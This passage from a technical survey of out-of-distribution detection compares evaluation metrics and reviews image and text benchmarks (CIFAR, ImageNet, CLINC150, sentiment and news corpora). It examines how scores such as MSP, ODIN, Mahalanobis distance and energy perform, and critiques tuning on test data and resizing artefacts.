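The rescaling step is a weakness because a single extreme input can change the result. Suppose the OOD input at 0.30 had scored −10, which is possible with an unbounded score such as a logit or a distance. That input would be much easier to detect, and AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same. But the range would grow from 0.69 to 10.99, so rescaling would squeeze the other nine scores together and AUTC would worsen from 30% to 39%. Even taking the logarithm of the original scores moves AUTC by about a point, although the same accept-or-reject decisions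 remain possible. AUTC is therefore a doubtful basis for comparing scores with different scales, such as MSP and energy.

Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, raise a different objection. They note that AUTC deliberately ignores whether the classifier labels ID inputs correctly, which is equally true of AUROC and FPR95, and they call the single threshold behind FPR95 arbitrary. (AUROC can be turned to the first problem: *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) applies the same formula to misclassified inputs by changing which inputs count as failures.) Their own measure, made for a model that predicts the quality of welds, combines accuracy on the two groups:

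OOD score = (βA + A − B) / (βA + A)

A is the accuracy on ID data, B is the accuracy on OOD data, and β is a weight set to 0.5. The aim is a high A and a low B. But the formula reduces to 1 − B/((1 + β)A), so only the ratio of the two accuracies affects how models rank. A model with accuracies of 90% and 45% gets the same score as one with 60% and 30%, and changing β never changes which of two models ranks higher. The measure also involves no accept-or-reject decision, so it shows how far accuracy drops on the new data, not whether a detector flagged the data. Finally, it needs correct labels for the OOD inputs. Welds on a different type of joint have such labels, because they are still either satisfactory or substandard, but inputs under a semantic shift do not.

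## Image tests run by the authors of new scores

Most scores first appear in a paper whose authors also choose the classifier, the OOD test sets and the earlier scores to compare. If the scores are post-hoc, the authors can run all of them on the same network and images, so any large difference in results must come from the scores or their settings. Such a comparison can show convincingly that a new score beats an old one in some tests. It is weaker evidence of how widely that advantage holds, because the authors pick the tests and set up the rival scores, but know their own score best and hope it will win.

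Before Hendrycks and Gimpel, work on anomalies in deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on one public dataset and took most of their OOD images from other public datasets. Later authors kept this setup but changed the datasets.

### What the small-image sets contain

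Most of the early tests use classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 32 × 32 pixels; 50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format and numbers, with 100 classes |
| SVHN | House numbers, 32 × 32 pixels; 26,032 test images |
| LSUN | 10,000 test photographs of ten kinds of scene |
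| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 test photographs from 200 ImageNet classes |
| iSUN | 8,925 photographs from SUN, a collection of scenes |
| Textures | 5,640 images of textural patterns |
| Places365 | Photographs of 365 kinds of scene |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no class in common, but some of their classes are similar. CIFAR-10 has "truck" and CIFAR-100 has "pickup truck", so a detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier is supposed to reject pickup trucks. Most images in the other sets look quite unlike CIFAR images.

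CIFAR classifiers take 32 × 32 pixel images, so larger photographs must first be cropped or shrunk. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) made two versions each of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, one with random 32 × 32 crops, which may show little more than a patch of wall, and one with whole photographs reduced to that size. Many later papers use these versions.

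### From MSP to energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the 95% AUROC for MSP on CIFAR-10 using a wide residual network, a type of convolutional network, and OOD images from SUN. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, MSP reached 91%. On a classifier of handwritten digits, it reached 96% when the OOD images were other handwritten characters and 85% when they were printed letters.

These figures may overstate performance. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the ID group once as all test images and once as only the correctly classified ones. Their chance levels fit the second description. Against random noise, ID images make up 49% of the CIFAR-10 test but 43% of the CIFAR-100 test, although both datasets have 10,000 test images. Misclassified images tend to have a low MSP, so leaving them out makes the test easier.

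Liang and colleagues proposed ODIN, which modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, and it first alters the image to raise the score, as the refined Mahalanobis score later did:

x̃ = x + ε × sign(gradient of log S(x))

Here S is the maximum softmax probability at temperature T, and ε is the size of the change to each pixel value. ODIN then uses S(x̃) as its score.

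In most of their tests on photographs, Liang and colleagues set T to 1,000. At such a high temperature, exp(−gap/T) is close to 1 − gap/T, where "gap" is the difference between the top logit and another one. With n classes, the score is therefore roughly

S(x) ≈ 1 / (n − (sum of gaps)/T)

and it ranks inputs by the sum of the gaps. Logits of (8, 7.5, 0) have gaps that add up to 8.5, and logits of (8, 5, 4) have gaps that add up to 7. The first input gets the higher score at high temperature, though its ordinary MSP is 0.62 against 0.94. A network that hesitates between cat and dog but firmly rules out trucks is thus no longer at a disadvantage. The change to the image helps for a different reason. ID images tend to have larger gradients, so a step of the same size raises their scores more.

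On a DenseNet (another convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%, the figure given in the abstract. Liang and colleagues also reported harder cases. With CIFAR-100 images as OOD data, FPR95 was 47.2% for ODIN and 57.1% for MSP. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the two were almost equal at 81.4% and 81.8%. When the classifier was trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested on the remaining 20, ODIN gained three points.

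Lee and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis score with MSP and ODIN on two networks, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn. The full version of their score, which alters the inputs and uses several layers, beat both in all 18 comparisons in their main results. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, FPR95 was 81% for MSP, 54% for ODIN and 9% for Mahalanobis. None of the 18 comparisons paired CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, where Ren and colleagues later found that the plain Mahalanobis distance performed poorly.

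The next step abandoned the rule that the classifier must stay unchanged. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned the classifier on a large set of outliers and added a term to the training loss that penalises confident predictions on them:

loss = usual loss on ID images + λ × (cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the output on outliers)

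For CIFAR classifiers, the researchers took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and removed the CIFAR images from it. They kept MSP as the score. Their FPR95 treats OOD images as the positive class, so AUROC is the better figure to compare with other papers. AUROC averaged over eight OOD sets rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100.

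Three of the eight sets contain only noise or random shapes. Excluding them reduces the CIFAR-100 gain from about 15 points to 10. On the nearest set, CIFAR-10, AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. A Places365 classifier likewise improved from 66.6% to 91.4% on textures but only from 61.5% to 63.1% on 69 further categories of scene. More varied outliers also helped. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes had an average AUPR of 78.5%. Using 30 classes raised this to 85.1%, and more classes added almost nothing.

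Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on six OOD sets with a wide residual network. On CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 33.0%, against 51.0% for MSP, but its AUROC was only one point higher (91.9% against 90.9%). On CIFAR-100, it improved on MSP by seven points of FPR95 and four of AUROC, but the Mahalanobis score had a much lower FPR95 (54.0% against 73.6%). The researchers then fine-tuned the network on outliers to widen the energy gap between in-distribution and outlier data. This lowered the energy score's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 to 47.5%, below both Mahalanobis and outlier exposure (58.1%).

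### Settings chosen on the test data

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's two settings, temperature and ε, separately for each OOD dataset. They held out 1,000 of the dataset's images, tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on those images. They then tested on the dataset's remaining images, so no image was used for both tuning and testing. But the settings were still fitted to the dataset used for the test, such as LSUN, or SVHN in a later paper. An operator can't tune a detector this way, because they don't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

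Lee and colleagues used logistic regression to fit the weights that combine the layer scores, training on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD set under test. In effect, part of the detector is a small classifier trained to tell CIFAR-100 from, say, SVHN.

To their credit, they also measured what happens without this help. They repeated the tuning with adversarial images, which are ID images altered slightly to mislead the network, in place of OOD images. These are the FPR95 figures for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100:

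| OOD set | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD images | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.7% | 37.3% | 87.8% | 8.1% | 58.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.6% | 50.8% | 66.5% | 9.1% | 29.7% |
| LSUN | 81.2% | 54.4% | 68.4% | 9.1% | 43.4% |

On SVHN, ODIN went from far better than MSP to worse. Mahalanobis stayed ahead of MSP throughout but lost much of its lead. The size of the drop varied by network, and with a DenseNet, the Mahalanobis results on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN barely changed. Lee and colleagues remark that their score without OOD tuning outperforms even ODIN with OOD tuning. By FPR95, this holds in 15 of their 18 comparisons, and the three exceptions all have SVHN as the OOD set.

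Liang and colleagues had concluded that the choice of tuning data seems unimportant. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN's FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet was 7.5% whether they tuned it on that set, on resized LSUN or on random noise, but 14.9% when they tuned it on cropped LSUN. These results reasonably support their conclusion for the sets they used, but they did not use SVHN, where ODIN suffered most in Lee and colleagues' test.

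Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, pointed out that the outliers available for tuning may differ from those encountered in use, and proposed a test with three datasets so that tuning and testing use different outliers. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) similarly chooses the settings on one OOD set and averages the results over all the others. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changes the search for ε so that it needs only ID data.

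Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich avoided the problem by making their own validation outliers. They averaged pairs of ID images, cut images into 16 tiles and shuffled them, inverted colours and added speckle. They chose λ using these images, without looking at the real test sets. They also re-ran an older method that trains a classifier alongside a generator of artificial outliers. Its inventors had tuned a new network for every test set. With default settings and one network for all sets, the method improved AUROC on CIFAR-10 by only 1.5 points and made FPR95 worse. Other settings may have given better results, but an operator facing unknown inputs would have no way to choose them.

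### Images that gave themselves away

The second fault is that incorrect resizing left artefacts in the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet sets, which made the images easy to detect from simple pixel statistics. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found this in *CSI* and released corrected versions.

A program can shrink a picture from 256 pixels across to 32 by averaging each eight-by-eight block of pixels, which gives a smooth result. It can also keep just one pixel from each block, which makes edges jagged and turns fine patterns into speckle. If the OOD images have this speckle and the CIFAR images don't, a score can separate them perfectly without any information about what they show. The test then measures how well a detector can detect bad resizing instead of unfamiliar scenes.

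Scores that use a network's early layers, which respond to edges and fine texture, should gain most from such a flaw. Lee and colleagues did find that distances computed in lower layers often separated LSUN and Tiny ImageNet better than distances in the final features. Liu and colleagues' results for a CIFAR-100 classifier are also suggestive, although they used only features from near the end of the network. Their FPR95 figures for four sets of scenes were:

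| OOD set | MSP | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 66.5% | 35.3% | 55.6% | 91.2% |
| LSUN, resized | 82.4% | 79.5% | 72.0% | 21.2% |
| iSUN, resized | 82.8% | 81.0% | 68.5% | 26.1% |
| Places365 | 82.8% | 80.6% | 87.9% | 88.8% |

Mahalanobis was the best of the four on the resized versions of LSUN and iSUN and the worst on the other two sets. Its overall lead of almost 20 points over energy depends on the resized sets. Without them, its average FPR95 is 69.2% and energy's is 70.3%. The artefacts are a plausible but unproven cause. Crops also differ from whole photographs in content, and on the CIFAR-10 classifier Mahalanobis did about equally well on both versions of LSUN.

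In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) objected to treating one dataset as OOD for another. Two datasets differ in many ways besides their classes, including cameras, framing and processing, and a detector gets credit for picking up any of these differences. They argued that a test is meaningful only if its designers say which differences matter for the application, and they recommended benchmarks based on semantic differences in object recognition.

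### The move to ImageNet

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) objected to the small images and short class lists. They trained one type of network on random subsets of ImageNet-1K and found that the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000. Results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, are therefore a poor guide to how a system with 1,000 classes will perform.

Huang and Li (2021) assembled four OOD sets at normal photographic resolution. They took 10,000 images of 110 plant classes from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They also took 10,000 images of 50 nature-related scenes, such as forests and icebergs, from SUN, and 10,000 images from 50 scene categories in Places. They used all of Textures. They picked the classes from the first three sources by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet, though later audits found ImageNet objects in some of the pictures.

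Their own method, MOS, sorts the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artefacts, and adds an "others" class to each. An OOD image should be classified as "others" in every group, so the score is minus the smallest of the eight "others" probabilities. MOS had an average FPR95 of 40.0%, compared with 54.3% for the best of the five other methods, but two of them did better on Textures. MOS also needs a specially trained last layer, so the comparison isn't of scores alone.

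Plants, landscapes and textures are mostly far from the animals and manufactured objects that dominate ImageNet, but the Semantic Shift Benchmark also includes closer classes. It takes classes from the full ImageNet, which has about 22,000, and sorts them by how close they are to the standard 1,000 in a hierarchy of word meanings. The close ones make up its hard half. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced Species, which contains organisms that even the full ImageNet lacks, so it also suits classifiers trained on all 22,000 classes. Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O for their paper on ViM by checking individual photographs from a general collection instead of relying on class labels.

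ImageNet-O consists of images that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes but that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of them. MSP on a ResNet-50 is therefore bound to do badly on these images. A new score's margin over that baseline on ImageNet-O overstates the improvement.

### The same score in another team's paper

A score often does worse in a paper that proposes a competing score than in the paper that introduced it. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, Liang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 44.0% for ODIN, while Lee and colleagues report 58.8%. Both report 83.3% for MSP, so the networks and images were probably very similar. ODIN's settings are the most likely source of the gap.

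Mahalanobis's results worsened much more. Lee and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 8.1% for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on SVHN, while Liu and colleagues, using a different network and a single layer of features, reported 57.5%. On ImageNet, Huang and Li found Mahalanobis worse than MSP on average, and its AUROC on the iNaturalist plants was 46.3%, below chance. These differences could have arisen without bad faith, because a complicated method has many parts that a rival can leave out or set badly, and its inventors have already spent months finding what works. Later sections cover comparisons in which one team runs all these scores under common rules.

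Even MSP, which has no settings, gives very different results on different networks. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and iSUN as the OOD set, Liang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.8% on a DenseNet, 92.5% on one wide residual network and 82.1% on another. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 95% with the same architecture as the last network, using SUN, the source of the iSUN images, as the OOD set. The AUROC differed by almost 13 points across Liang and colleagues' three networks, while replacing MSP with ODIN raised it by at most four points on any of them.

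## Tests on text classifiers

The earliest text tests copied the design of the image tests. Researchers trained a classifier on one corpus (a collection of texts), such as film reviews, and took the unfamiliar inputs from another. In other common designs, researchers hold back some classes of a corpus during training, keep the task but change the source of the text, or write new requests that no label fits. Results depend heavily on the design. Detectors separate unrelated corpora almost perfectly, but with the same kind of network they often reach an AUROC of only about 80% on held-out news topics.

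### CLINC150 and other sets of requests

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset known as CLINC150, which contains 23,700 short requests for testing digital assistants. Of these, 22,500 are in-scope, meaning each expresses one of 150 intents (actions the assistant supports) in ten domains such as banking and travel. For example, "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" has the intent "transfer". The other 1,200 requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", are out-of-scope because they match none of the intents.

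Each intent has 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test requests. There are 100 out-of-scope requests for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing, so the standard test set has 4,500 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs.

Crowd workers wrote all the requests. Some out-of-scope requests are mistakes, written for one of the 150 intents but matching none of them. Others came from prompts on topics that the researchers found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the requests from these prompts were out-of-scope, and sorting them required expert knowledge of all 150 intents. In-scope and out-of-scope requests have a similar style because the researchers collected them in the same way, so length and format do little to help a detector. The researchers put all of a worker's in-scope requests into the same split, which keeps near-copies of training requests out of the test data.

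Larson and colleagues found that the classifiers of the time handled known intents well but often missed out-of-scope requests. BERT, a language model they fine-tuned on the intents, labelled 96% of in-scope requests correctly. When requests were rejected if the model's top probability fell below a threshold, it caught only 52% of the out-of-scope ones. When it was instead trained with out-of-scope examples as a 151st class, it caught 40% with 100 examples and 59% with 250.

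These figures look poor next to the AUROCs above 95% in later papers partly because of how the researchers chose the threshold. They picked the value with the best validation score across all intents, counting out-of-scope as one more intent. The validation set has 3,000 in-scope requests and 100 out-of-scope ones. If the score was plain accuracy, wrongly rejecting 1% of the in-scope requests lowered it as much as accepting 30 of the 100 out-of-scope ones, which favours a threshold that rejects few requests.

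Later papers use the dataset in different ways, so two results on "CLINC150" may come from different tests. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 out-of-scope requests into the test set. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) re-splits the data 6:1:3, which may put requests by the same worker in more than one part. According to *Agentic Clustering* (2026), two papers on grouping texts with language models drop the out-of-scope requests.

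Most other intent sets have no out-of-scope requests, so researchers leave some of the intents out of training and treat them as unknown. Banking77 has 13,083 queries from bank customers, sorted into 77 intents, and StackOverflow has 20 classes of 1,000 short technical texts each. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification* trains on 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and repeats each test five times. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, separately for known and unknown intents. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the chosen threshold and on the mix of known and unknown intents in the test set.

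*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) used ROSTD and SNIPS as well as CLINC150. ROSTD adds about 4,500 OOD requests, most of them subjective, vague or over-emotional, to an existing set of assistant requests with 12 classes. SNIPS has only seven intents, and the researchers repeatedly held out a random selection of them, keeping about 75% of the data as ID.

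### Corpora for the other designs

Most of the remaining tests use a few public corpora. The word counts below come from *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023).

| Corpus | Contents | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | About 18,000 posts to online discussion groups on 20 topics | Over 200 words |
| News Category | About 210,000 HuffPost headlines in 42 classes | 10 words |
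| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 10 words |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews, positive or negative | 231 words |
| Yelp Polarity | Customer reviews of businesses, positive or negative | 133 words |

SNLI, MNLI and RTE are datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Benchmarks use them both to train classifiers and to supply unrelated text for testing classifiers trained on other data.

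These corpora can be combined in several ways. A newsgroup topic classifier can be tested on sentence pairs from SNLI, an unrelated corpus. A classifier trained on the five most frequent News Category classes can be tested on the held-out classes, which come from the same publisher. A sentiment classifier trained on IMDB can be tested on Yelp, where the task and both labels still apply.

### Semantic and background shift

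*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) sorts these tests into semantic shifts and background shifts, according to which features of the text mainly change. Semantic features depend on the label, like the word "best" in a positive review, while background features, like the words "movie" and "book", do not. An assistant for booking flights faces a semantic shift when it receives a request for meal vouchers, and a classifier of film reviews faces a background shift when it receives book reviews.

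Some papers on text classifiers leave out tests that combine corpora from different tasks, as when a sentiment classifier is given sentence pairs, on the grounds that users usually know what a system is for and such inputs are rare in practice. Many other text papers test mainly on such combinations.

The division leads to a prediction about which detectors should work. Suppose that a text x consists of semantic features s and background features b, that the two are independent within each class, and that b does not depend on the class y. Bayes' rule then gives

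p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) × p(b | y) × p(y) ∝ p(s | y) × p(y)

The background term is the same for every class, so it cancels. An ideal classifier's probabilities, and therefore its MSP, depend only on the semantic features s, so they cannot be used to detect a change in the background b. The probability of the text itself, p(x) = p(s) × p(b), falls when either part becomes unusual, but ordinary variation in the background can hide a small change in the semantic features.

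To test this, Arora and colleagues compared the MSP of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, with the text likelihood from GPT-2, a language model that they fine-tuned on the ID texts. GPT-2 estimates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the preceding ones. The score is

S(x) = exp((log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})) / T)

where T is the number of tokens. This is one divided by the model's perplexity. Without the division by T, long texts would score lower than short ones almost whatever they contained. The likelihood score needs a second trained network about as large as the classifier, so it isn't a post-hoc score in the sense used so far.

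As a check on difficulty, they also trained a simple classifier on word counts to tell ID from OOD texts, using 80% of the test data. No real detector has OOD examples of this sort. These are the AUROCs for six of their 14 pairs:

| ID set | OOD set | Shift | MSP | Text likelihood | Word counts, with OOD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, top 5 classes | News, other classes | Semantic | 78.9% | 60.2% | 72.0% |
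| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, other classes | Semantic | 88.8% | 75.4% | 99.6% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 57.5% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| IMDB | Yelp | Background | 67.1% | 77.9% | 100.0% |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 75.6% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 76.5% | 68.0% | 96.7% |

DBPedia consists of descriptions from Wikipedia. MSP did better on both semantic shifts, and text likelihood did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, all except MNLI against RTE. The results fit the prediction well, although two pairs are weak evidence for the part about semantic shifts.

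A low AUROC for MSP on a background shift isn't necessarily a fault. The SST-2 classifier labelled 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than its 93.8% on SST-2. Rejecting those reviews would discard inputs that the classifier handles well and that are not OOD under the narrow definition. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the classifier to such shifts may be better than detecting them. In other dataset pairs, the shift reduced accuracy. A classifier trained on SNLI fell from 90.1% accuracy to 67.5% on RTE, so a warning would have been useful.

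Arora and colleagues also tested texts designed to mislead classifiers. In one set, crowd workers edited IMDB reviews as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. MSP separated the edited reviews from the originals with an AUROC of 63.7%, and text likelihood did so with 53.5%. They call this a semantic shift, but either "positive" or "negative" is still a correct label for each edited review.

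Text likelihood has a weakness of its own, because language models assign high probability to repetition. When a test set appended "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each MNLI pair, the AUROC of text likelihood fell to 19.6%. The padded texts scored as far more familiar than normal ones. MSP stayed close to chance, at 51.6%. (Li and colleagues report further failures on natural language inference, which a later section covers.)

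### From recurrent networks to pretrained transformers

Results differed between test designs in Hendrycks and Gimpel's first tests. MSP had an AUROC of 95% on product reviews but only 75% when they trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 newsgroups and tested it on the other five.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich applied outlier exposure to three text classifiers, one trained on 20 Newsgroups, one on SST and one on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they need. They used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers and kept MSP as the score. The average AUROC rose from 75.5% to 95.4%. Because the OOD texts came from other corpora, this result is weak evidence of how much outlier exposure would help with held-out classes.

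The text classifiers in early tests were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and learn almost entirely from the labelled data. Pretrained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa first learn to fill in missing words in a very large body of text, and researchers then fine-tune them on the labelled classes. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found that these transformers detect unfamiliar text with maximum softmax probability (MSP) better than earlier networks, many of which did worse than chance.

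Podolskiy and colleagues then compared networks and scores on the intent sets. Each AUROC below is an average over ten runs.

| Network and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, MSP | 91.5% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Recurrent network, MSP | 90.9% | 73.7% | 81.7% |
| Convolutional network, MSP | 94.1% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

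On CLINC150, changing the network from word counts to RoBERTa raised the AUROC by 5.6 points, and changing the score from MSP to Mahalanobis distance added another 1.3 points. The change of score also reduced the share of out-of-scope requests accepted from 12.5% to 7.3% at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ID requests. With BERT instead of RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 97.3%, slightly above the 96.9% that Podolskiy and colleagues quote for SNGP, a single-pass uncertainty method covered in the next section.

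The SNIPS figures are much less certain. RoBERTa with Mahalanobis had an AUROC with a standard deviation of 1.9 points and an FPR95 of 11.2% with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. Most of this variation comes from which intents the researchers hid. If they hid requests to find a creative work and kept requests to find a film screening, the two groups were hard to tell apart.

Podolskiy and colleagues also looked at the worst errors on CLINC150. Some were labeling mistakes, such as a request for today's weather forecast that is labeled out-of-scope even though there is a weather intent. Others were out-of-scope requests that resembled supported ones. For example, the detector accepted a question about an actress's age, while the supported intent is for questions about the assistant's own age. It also accepted a request to read out a friend's text message, because sending a text message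 is a supported intent.

### Detection without fine-tuning

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) examined whether a detector needs the classifier. They used features from a RoBERTa model that had not been fine-tuned to compute Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances to the ID texts, and compared the results with those of fine-tuned versions.

With 20 Newsgroups as the ID set and seven other corpora as OOD sets, the untuned network had an FPR95 of 0% on six of the OOD sets and under 2% on the seventh, IMDB. The standard fine-tuned network, with Mahalanobis distance, had FPR95s from 9% to 29% on the same sets. On a background shift, with IMDB as the ID set and SST-2 as the OOD set, the untuned network's FPR95 was 0.4%, against 61.8% for the fine-tuned one.

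On held-out News Category classes the order reversed:

| Network | Nearest neighbours, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned RoBERTa | 81.6% | 55.0% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 92.5% | 87.7% |

Uppaal and colleagues explain both results by how the features are arranged. In the untuned network, all texts from one source form a single cluster, so texts from another source lie outside it, but texts on new topics from the same source lie within it. Fine-tuning splits the cluster into one per class. This opens gaps where new topics can fall, but it also spreads the ID texts out, so texts from another source can end up between the class clusters. Unrelated corpora became harder to separate as fine-tuning went on. In one comparison, with a RoBERTa model further pretrained on the ID texts, AUROC fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten.

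The untuned network's accuracy on 20 Newsgroups was 5%, which is chance for 20 topics. Training only a new last layer on top of the frozen network raised accuracy to 61%, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. An operator who wants both accurate labels and this kind of detection therefore has to run two networks, which is less convenient than using one model for both.

Uppaal and colleagues use "semantic shift" for the dataset pairs that include 20 Newsgroups. Arora and colleagues would exclude most of these pairs because the task also changes, and they use the term for tests such as those with held-out news classes. Comparing the two papers' results for "semantic shift" therefore means comparing the easiest text tests with some of the hardest.

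### Post-hoc scores side by side

Baran and colleagues tested eight post-hoc scores on one architecture, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, with five training runs per task. They merged the most similar News Category classes, trained on seven of the resulting 17, and held out the other ten. These are the AUROCs of four scores:

| OOD set | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out headline classes | 74.2% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 79.9% |
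| Tweets on similar topics | 74.8% | 84.8% | 92.9% | 89.2% |
| SST-2 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| IMDB | 96.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 90.6% |
| Texts in other languages | 95.1% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| Scrambled text from the known classes | 59.0% | 60.1% | 67.6% | 60.7% |

Nearest-neighbour distance was best in every row. Two of the other scores did worse than MSP throughout, but Baran and colleagues used the settings from the original image papers and didn't search for better ones, so those two scores may have done worse because the settings don't suit text.

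The last row gives results for nonsense headlines, made by shuffling the words of each known class across its headlines. A person would reject these at once, but none of the eight scores exceeded 68%, which suggests that the classifier relies mostly on which words occur and little on their order.

A second set of tests used three groups of newsgroups, on computers, politics and sport, as ID and OOD sets in turn. Even MSP scored at least 89.8% on every pair, and ViM scored at least 97.3%. These are semantic shifts too, since a classifier of computer topics has no label for ice hockey. The difficulty of a semantic shift therefore depends on how much vocabulary the new classes share with the known ones.

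On pairs of sentiment corpora, energy did no better than MSP on average, while nearest neighbours and ViM did much better. With IMDB as the ID set and Yelp as the OOD set, MSP reached 76.0% and ViM 98.4%. These results qualify the choice Arora and colleagues offer between classifier confidence and text likelihood, because one network can produce a score that works for both kinds of shift. A fine-tuned classifier's features still contain information about the background, even though its probabilities reveal little of it.

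Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, compared six post-hoc scores. For the three with settings to tune (ODIN, ReAct and DICE), they reported the best result on each test pair, the same practice that inflated ODIN's results on images. It made little difference here, as the Mahalanobis score beat all three without any tuning, both on CLINC150 (AUROC 97.6%) and on held-out news classes (79.8%). Its FPR95 on the news classes was still 68.7%, so a system with the usual threshold would accept more than two thirds of the headlines it has no class for.

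Kim and colleagues' own method makes artificial outliers by hiding the words in a training text to which the network pays most attention. It hides one after another until the text lies further from its class than any real training text. The network then learns to treat these texts as an extra class. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, left the network alone and changed the features. Instead of taking the single vector that feeds the last layer, they averaged the vectors of all tokens in all layers. Both teams used Mahalanobis distance, and both improved it far more on background shifts:

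| Method | Background shift, AUROC | Held-out news classes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged features (Chen and colleagues) | 69.9% → 97.6% (SST-2, IMDB) | 83.4% → 83.8% |
| Artificial outliers (Kim and colleagues) | 64.6% → 92.8% (SST-2, Yelp) | 79.8% → 81.8% |

Averages over many corpora can hide small gains on particular kinds of shift. Chen and colleagues reduced the average false alarm rate at 95% detection from 17.4% to 3.1% in their main tests, where the ID and OOD texts come from different tasks. But on new topics from the same source, the AUROC rose by 0.4 points.

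The same score also gives different results in different papers, as it does on images. For a RoBERTa trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp, the AUROC of MSP was 57.5% in Arora et al., 67.1% in Kim et al. and 75.7% in Baran et al. The teams trained on different amounts of data and for different lengths of time. The 18-point spread is larger than most gaps between scores within any one of the papers.

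### Why held-out classes remain hard

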